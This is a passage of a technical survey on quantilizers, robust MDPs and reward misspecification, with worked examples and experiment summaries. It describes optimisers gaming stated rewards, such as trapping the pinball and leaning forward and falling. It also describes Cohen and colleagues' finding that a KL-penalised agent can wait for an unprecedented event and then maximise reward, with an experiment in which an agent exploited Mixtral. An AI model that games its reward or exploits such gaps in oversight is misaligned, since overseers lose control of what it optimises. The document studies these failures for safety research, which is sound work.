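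When the long-run average reward replaces discounting, a policy that remembers the past can beat every stationary one, even with state rectangularity. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, prove that stationary policies suffice against an adversary with memory whenever an average-reward version of the robust Bellman equation has a solution. For closed convex sets, a solution exists if, in every model, the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. The three-action example fails this condition because the agent can never leave A, B or C.

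### Charging the adversary for divergence

Instead of limiting the adversary to a ball, a designer can let it choose any transitions and charge it for departing from T. With a price θ per unit of KL divergence, the robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = (1−λ)R(s) + λ max_a min_p [Σ_s′ p(s′)V(s′) + θ KL(p‖T(·|s,a))].

The inner minimum has a closed form:

−θ ln Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) exp(−V(s′)/θ).

The adversary's best move multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by exp(−V(s′)/θ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Averaging the next state's value with these new probabilities gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

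The parameters θ and η have opposite effects on the agent's caution. Both can be read as penalties, with θ applied to the adversary and η to the agent. A high θ penalizes the adversary heavily for changes, and as θ grows the agent's policy approaches an ordinary optimal one. As θ approaches 0, the agent prepares for the worst next state that T allows. A high η, like a large radius, makes the agent more cautious.

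η and θ also measure different things, since η is an amount of reward and θ is an exchange rate between reward and divergence. An audit of states can estimate η, but an audit of the transitions can't directly measure θ. Both parameters have to change when the units of reward do, whereas the radius of a ball does not.

In the three-action example, the KL adversary cannot change the outcome of a or b, because each leads to one state for certain and moving any probability to another state would carry an infinite penalty. Against c, it can only shift probability from C to B. With θ = 4, it lowers the chance of C from 50 to 12 per cent. The outcome is then worth 3.95 on average before discounting, and the adversary's penalty adds 1.31, so c scores 5.26. A ball of radius 0.33 gives the same worst case but adds no penalty, so c scores 3.95. Even as θ approaches 0, c never scores below 3, the score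 of b, so the agent plays c for every θ.

The charged version's guarantee weakens gradually as the transitions move away from T, whereas a ball gives no guarantee for transitions outside it. For any transitions T′, the policy's value is at least V, averaged over the starting states, minus θ times the discounted divergence of T′ from T along the run. With θ = 4, always playing c has a charged value of 2.63 after discounting. If the real chance of C is 30 per cent, the divergence of 0.082 occurs once and has weight 0.5, so the policy's value is guaranteed to be at least 2.63 − 0.16 = 2.47. Its actual value is 2.7.

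### Converting transition errors into reward errors

For one fixed policy, any change in the transitions has the same effect as some change in the reward. Let π be stationary, T′ the true transitions, and V′(s) the value of π from state s under T′. Define

L(s) = [λ/(1−λ)] Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ [T(s′|s,a) − T′(s′|s,a)] V′(s′).

This is the drop in the average value of the next state, rescaled to the units of a single reward. Substituting it into the equation for V′ gives

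V′(s) = (1−λ)[R(s) − L(s)] + λ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a)V′(s′),

which is the equation for the value of π under the nominal transitions with reward R − L. The total loss is therefore Σ_s Z_π(s)L(s), where Z_π is the occupancy under T. When the adversary moves a tenth of the probability after c from C to A, L is 1 in the start state. The policy spends half its time there and loses 0.5, which is the fall from 3.5 to 3.0 in the table.

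Kumar and colleagues use a formula of this kind for rectangular norm balls. A policy's worst-case loss is the sum, over states and actions, of its occupancy times the radius times the spread of the policy's own worst-case values. The formula requires a radius small enough that no probability becomes negative, which rules out every positive radius in the three-action example because some transitions there have probability 0.

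But L contains V′, which depends on everything the policy does later. Suppose the boat in the two-state race starts in the lagoon, with λ = 0.8 and the stated rewards of 0.5 on the course and 1 in the lagoon. The nominal model assumes that circling always works, but a current actually sweeps the boat back onto the course one time in ten. The current is equivalent to a penalty on the lagoon of 0.037 for a pilot who turns straight back in, and of 0.143 for one who stays on the course from then on. Both pilots circle whenever they are in the lagoon, so even a penalty set for each pair of state and action would have to differ between them.

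Kosoy's adversary can also choose a different penalty for each policy, but always from the same set. The set of rewards that reproduces the effect of a given set of transitions, however, changes with the policy, so no single budget on hidden losses under σ describes it exactly.

A designer could still choose an η large enough to cover every transition error. With δ = 0.1 in the three-action example, L in the start state is at most 1 for every policy. The reference policy spends half its time there, so η = 0.5 is enough. But at η = 0.5 the quantilal policy is the same as σ and guarantees only 0.4, while always playing c guarantees 3.0 against the same transition errors. The larger budget also allows penalties on C that no change in the transitions could produce.

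An adversary that changes transitions cannot always imitate one that penalizes rewards. If it can move probability mass δ in some state, the largest penalty it can imitate there is λδ/(1−λ) times the gap between the best and worst values of V′. It also cannot push a policy's value below the lowest stated reward. By contrast, at η = 0.5, Kosoy's adversary can hold an agent that always plays c to a value of −1.5, although no stated reward in the example is negative.

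### Comparison of the methods

Every method in the table needs a nominal model of the transitions, and only the quantilal policy also needs a trusted policy. For the robust methods that use a set of possible transitions, the guarantee holds if the true transitions are in the set.

| Method | What is uncertain | What the budget measures | Reference policy | Policy type | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
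| Quantilal policy | Rewards, downwards only | η: average hidden loss under σ | Yes | Stationary, may randomise | One linear program | True value of at least QV, if η is large enough |
| Shared reward budget | Rewards, in either direction | α: total size of the errors | No, unless it supplies weights | Stationary, may randomise | Gradient method | Stated value minus α times a norm of the occupancy |
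| State-action rectangular set | Transitions | Distance from T for each state and action | No | Stationary, deterministic | Robust Bellman recursion; exact in polynomial time for fixed λ and linear constraints | Worst value in the set |
| State rectangular convex set | Transitions | Distance from T in each state, which actions may share | No | Stationary, may randomise | Robust Bellman recursion; exact answers may be irrational | Worst value in the set |
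| General linked set | Transitions | Varies; can be a total over all states | No | May need memory | NP-hard, even for one fixed policy | Worst value in the set |
| Divergence charge | Transitions | θ: price per unit of divergence | No | Stationary, deterministic | Recursion with a closed formula | Charged value minus θ times the discounted divergence |

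## When the guarantee fails, and what experiments show

The lower bound QV is a theorem, so it can fail only if one of its assumptions is false. It assumes that the average overstatement under σ is at most η, and that the designer knows how often σ visits each state and where each action leads. Any of these assumptions could be false in a real project.

### Hidden benefits

A designer may know only the net error of the stated reward, for instance that things usually turn out well when people do the job. The bound for that case also assumed that no action's true utility exceeds its stated utility by more than a known amount. Carey studies single choices without that assumption. Each action has a hidden reward, its true utility minus its stated utility, which can be positive or negative and averages at least −k under σ. The best policy depends on how large the hidden reward of a single action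 can be.

| Limits on hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| No action is better than stated by more than a known amount | A quantilizer |
| No action is worse than stated by more than a known amount | An optimiser or a copy of σ |
| No limits | A copy of σ |

For the second row, let m be the largest amount by which an action can fall short of its stated utility. An optimiser, which always takes the action with the highest stated utility, guarantees that utility minus m. A copy of σ guarantees σ's stated utility minus k. Carey proves that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of these two values.

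The proof treats any policy as a mixture of a copy of σ and a remainder that avoids some action that σ takes. The adversary makes that action very good and every other action m worse than stated. The good action keeps σ's average at −k, but the remainder never takes it and so loses m every time. The policy's result is therefore an average of the guarantee for copying σ and a result no better than the optimiser's guarantee.

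In the trading example with k = 0.5 and m = 5, always cornering the market guarantees 5, copying the traders guarantees 1.7, and the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 0.5. With m = 9, the guarantees are 1, 1.7 and −3.5, respectively. The quantilizer has the lowest guarantee in both cases.

If hidden costs and benefits have no limit, any departure from σ can be ruinous. Suppose holding has a hidden benefit of 2M and cornering the market has a hidden cost of 20M. Traders hold half the time and corner the market one time in twenty, so the two effects cancel out on average. The 0.2-quantilizer never holds and corners the market a quarter of the time, so it loses 5M on average, which has no upper bound because M can be any size.

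The bound fails because the maximum ratio limits how much more often the agent visits a state than σ does, but not how much less often. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug with hidden side effects, then see each patient again and treat the side effects, so their overall results are good. An agent that prescribes the drug as often as they do but skips most of the second visits could have a maximum ratio close to 1 and still do far more harm. QV remains a valid lower bound if η covers all the harm the drug does before the second visit, but a designer who sets η from the patients' overall results will set it much too low.

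### Errors in the reference policy's occupancy

The designer has only an estimate of Z_σ. If a state's true share is a tenth of the estimate, then its true ratio and the worst-case loss from a penalty there are both ten times their calculated values.

Suppose that in the three-action example the designer estimates that σ plays c once in 10 times, but σ really plays it once in 100 times and makes up the difference with a. With η = 0.3, the designer has the agent play b and c equally often and expects a guarantee of 1.0. But the agent visits C 50 times as often as σ does, so the real guarantee is 2.5 − 0.3 × 50 = −12.5. With the correct estimate, the agent would have copied σ and guaranteed 0.33.

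Errors of this size are easy to make with rare states. If σ ends up in a state once in 1,000 sampled runs, the natural estimate of that state's share is 0.1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval starts at about 0.0025 per cent, a fortieth of the estimate. A cautious designer can use the low end of the interval for every state. This makes the calculated ratios too large rather than too small, so the guarantee still holds, but the agent must avoid every state that did not appear in the sample.

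### Learned imitators

Large tasks have too many states to list, so designers usually train a model to imitate the demonstrators and use it as the reference. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a generative model under a suitable condition, such as a high stated reward. If the condition has probability q under the model, conditioning on it makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as before. This is the quantilizer's ratio limit, but it holds relative to the model, which may differ from the demonstrators.

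Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how much this difference can matter. Suppose the demonstrators never press a certain button, the imitator presses it with probability 0.005, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitator. The KL divergence of the demonstrators from the imitator is about 0.005, and that of the agent from the imitator is 0, but that of the agent from the demonstrators is infinite.

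The maximum ratio has the same problem. The agent's ratio to the demonstrators is at most its ratio to the imitator times the imitator's ratio to the demonstrators. Training does little to control the last factor, because it mainly raises the imitator's probability when it is too low on something the demonstrators did, and hardly affects a small probability on something they never do.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more data helps very little, even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator starts with every computer program that could describe the demonstrators' behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A program that predicts the demonstrators well can be extended with an instruction to predict reward-maximising behaviour once some unprecedented event occurs. The original and extended programs make the same predictions until the event, so no data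 from before it can favour one over the other. The extended program's weight relative to the original's therefore depends only on how many bits the extra instruction takes.

If the instruction takes 30 bits, the imitator gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion after the event. An agent with a KL penalty can wait for the event and then maximise reward for the rest of its run, with a total KL divergence of only about 30 bits (21 nats), however safe the demonstrators were. With more training data, the simplest unprecedented event becomes harder to describe, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

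A penalty on the maximum ratio does better here. If we treat the whole run as one choice, the same behaviour has a ratio of up to about a billion, so the penalty can reach a billion times η. But η must then describe the imitator's hidden loss rather than the people's. If reward-maximising behaviour would do damage worth 10 billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds 10 to the imitator's average loss, and an ordinary audit would almost certainly miss it.

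Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a KL penalty towards the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment does not show whether near-optimal policies are simple in practice, as their theory assumes. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation.

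An imitator can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a test with reference policies whose average actions earned 60 per cent of the best possible performance. The policies differed only in the variance of their actions. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL penalty grew enormously, training became unstable and returns fell. The maximum ratio would be at least as sensitive, because a narrow reference gives even slightly different actions almost no probability. Such overconfidence mostly reduces performance, whereas giving forbidden actions too much probability weakens the guarantee.

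### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the stated reward differs from the true one.

| Task | Demonstrations | Stated reward | True reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | −1 for each step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance | Leaned forward and fell |
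| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a charge for time with the ball trapped | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The Mountain Car and Hopper demonstrations came from people playing by hand, and the Video Pinball ones came from a public dataset. The counts for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735 rather than 3,835. Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the top fraction q of the demonstrated runs, ranked by stated reward, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with imitation of all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that optimised the stated reward.

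The quantilizers beat the optimisers on true reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement over imitation in Hopper, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for the optimisers but not in general for imitation.

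These results don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball has an upper limit on hidden reward, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score, yet quantilizers did not do best there. Quantilizers had no guarantee in Hopper, but the human players who leaned forward more also tended to perform better, so selecting demonstrations with more lean tended to select better ones.

Small samples may explain part of the gap. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer learns from about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the networks are trained only on samples from the reference distribution and only approximate the quantilizer, so the guarantee may not carry over to them. Each task also has only one hidden reward, and a policy with a better worst case can still do worse on a particular reward.

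### Experiments with corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues used no demonstrations. Their quantilizing agent stays in the state that it picks at random from those above its cut-off, δ. To see where the cut-off comes from, suppose that a fraction f of all states have a wrong reward, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that high rewards are common, so that for any δ at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. Then at most f/(1−δ) of the states that pass the cut-off are wrong. In the worst case those are worth 0 and the rest exactly δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

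δ(1 − f/(1−δ)).

This is largest at δ = 1 − √f, which gives a long-run average regret of at most 1 − (1−√f)².

Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the others had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard learning algorithm, and its softmax version chooses actions at random but favours those that look better. The last column shows what an agent would get by choosing with equal probability among the goal tiles and the corrupted tile.

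| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Equal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent did about as well as expected from an equal choice and far better than the learning algorithms. With one goal tile and a high cut-off, it did much worse, and the paper does not explain why. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupted tile stays there. The theorem doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are worth only 0.1. If it did, it would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 for f = 1/25 and δ = 0.8.

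If we ignore travel between tiles and σ spends equal time on all 25, the average overstatement is 1/25, so η = 0.04. Like this agent, the quantilal policy then divides its time equally among the goal tiles and the corrupted tile, and it guarantees exactly the values in the last column.

In most environments an agent can't stay in whichever state it chooses, and choosing at random among high-reward policies doesn't solve the problem of corrupted reward. If many routes lead to one corrupted state, most of those policies may get their reward there. Softmax does badly for a similar reason when many actions lead to the same corrupted state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general agent that randomises over policies supported by separate groups of states. They describe it as unsuitable for practical use, because it has to evaluate every stationary policy, and its bound is weak when the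 agent must spend much of its time travelling. Kosoy's penalties apply to states, so extra routes to a state give the agent no extra protection in the calculation.

None of these experiments uses Kosoy's exact algorithm, and there appears to be no published direct test of it. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with occupancy penalties come closest. In them, results tended to be less sensitive to the strength of the penalty with χ² than with KL. A simulation in which every assumption holds would only confirm Kosoy's theorem, so testing whether people can estimate η and Z_σ well enough on a real task would be more useful.

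### Repetition, successors and competence

Even if the estimates are right at first, repeated quantilization can undo the limit. Suppose a designer uses each quantilal agent as the reference policy for the next. The maximum ratios can multiply, so after five rounds with a ratio of 10, the last agent may visit some state 100,000 times as often as the original reference policy σ.

In the three-action example with η = 0.3, the first agent plays b and c equally. If the designer takes this agent as the new σ and keeps η at 0.3, the linear program's solution is to always play c, with an apparent guarantee of 2.9. The real guarantee is 0.5, because the first agent can lose up to 1.5 on average to the hidden penalties, five times as much as the original σ can. If the designer raises η to 1.5, the second agent has the same policy as the first and the guarantee stays at 1.0. The designer can avoid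 the problem by multiplying η by the maximum ratio after each round, or by keeping the original σ as the reference in every round.

Another objection is that a quantilal agent has no particular reason to make its successors quantilal. As with single choices, it will seldom build a maximiser if σ seldom does. In an MDP, if the states record whether a maximiser is running and σ never starts one, the agent never will either. But this is little help if σ is a software engineer who writes optimisers every day, or if the states don't distinguish a harmless program from a dangerous one.

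The agent's competence also depends on σ. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and σ succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that always succeeds needs a maximum ratio of at least 10,000, which is worthwhile only if η is below 0.0001. Quantilal policies are therefore better suited to tasks people already do fairly well than to tasks they almost never manage.

A random reference policy wouldn't remove this dependence. If σ types random bits, it produces any given program of n bits with probability 2^(−n). A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) then achieves at least as high a stated utility as an optimiser that picks the best program of that length. For large enough n, programs of that length include some that could do serious harm. A random σ is safe only if it produces harmful behaviour so rarely that the expected harm is still small when multiplied by 1/q.

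### Unknown environments

If the designer's transition probabilities are wrong, the calculated ratios may be wrong too. Suppose that in the three-action example c always leads to C, but in the designer's model it does so only half the time. Observers correctly find that σ, which plays c one time in ten, spends 0.05 of its time in C. According to the model, an agent that plays b and c equally would spend 0.125 of its time in C, 2.5 times σ's share. The agent actually spends 0.25 of its time there, so the true ratio is 5.

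An agent could learn the transitions by trial and error, but some mistakes are irreversible. Kosoy calls a state a trap if an agent that enters it can never again get close to the best possible long-run result. Suppose an agent must open one of two identical-looking doors, one of which leads to a trap. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible world in which it enters the trap with probability at least one half. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem only by assuming that their agent can always get back from any state, since it explores at random until it has visited them all.

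A trusted policy can help because it usually avoids traps. If σ spends 0.1 per cent of its discounted time in traps and the agent's maximum ratio is 10, the agent spends at most 1 per cent of its discounted time there, even if nobody knows where the traps are. In 2018 Kosoy planned to use this idea to extend quantilal policies to unknown MDPs. But the agent can't calculate its own maximum ratio without knowing the transitions.

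Kosoy also planned to let the agent learn σ as it went along, by observing an advisor. This would combine quantilal policies with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can act or hand the decision to an advisor, usually a person. The performance bound would be relative to a kind of quantilum value, with an extra loss proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps. Kosoy also listed extending the work to environments with hidden or continuous states.

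Part of this plan led to Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning. MIRI reports that the paper proves a bound on regret in a single run without assuming that the environment is free of traps. The algorithm samples a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true, while a separate routine decides which actions to delegate. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the algorithm in advance for a chosen discount parameter.

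The proof also needs a stronger assumption about the advisor than Kosoy's original plan did. The advisor must avoid traps and take the best action at least occasionally, whereas a quantilal reference policy may suffer some hidden loss. MIRI describes two related results that the paper leaves out. In the first, under certain assumptions, nobody can tamper with the agent's reward or advice, and not even the advisor can lead the agent into a state where such tampering happens. The second uses weaker assumptions about the advisor, and the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

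Kosoy has accepted that the current version of delegation does more or less the same job as having a person approve every action, but takes less of the person's time because the agent delegates less as it learns. Kosoy was aiming for a softer version, in which the agent rarely falls into traps as long as its policy stays close to the advisor's, by a measure similar to D∞, but the 2019 paper does not prove such a result. Kosoy's later work with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism addresses a different weakness, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. It allows hypotheses that predict only some features of the world, and the agent prepares for the worst case among the possibilities they leave open.
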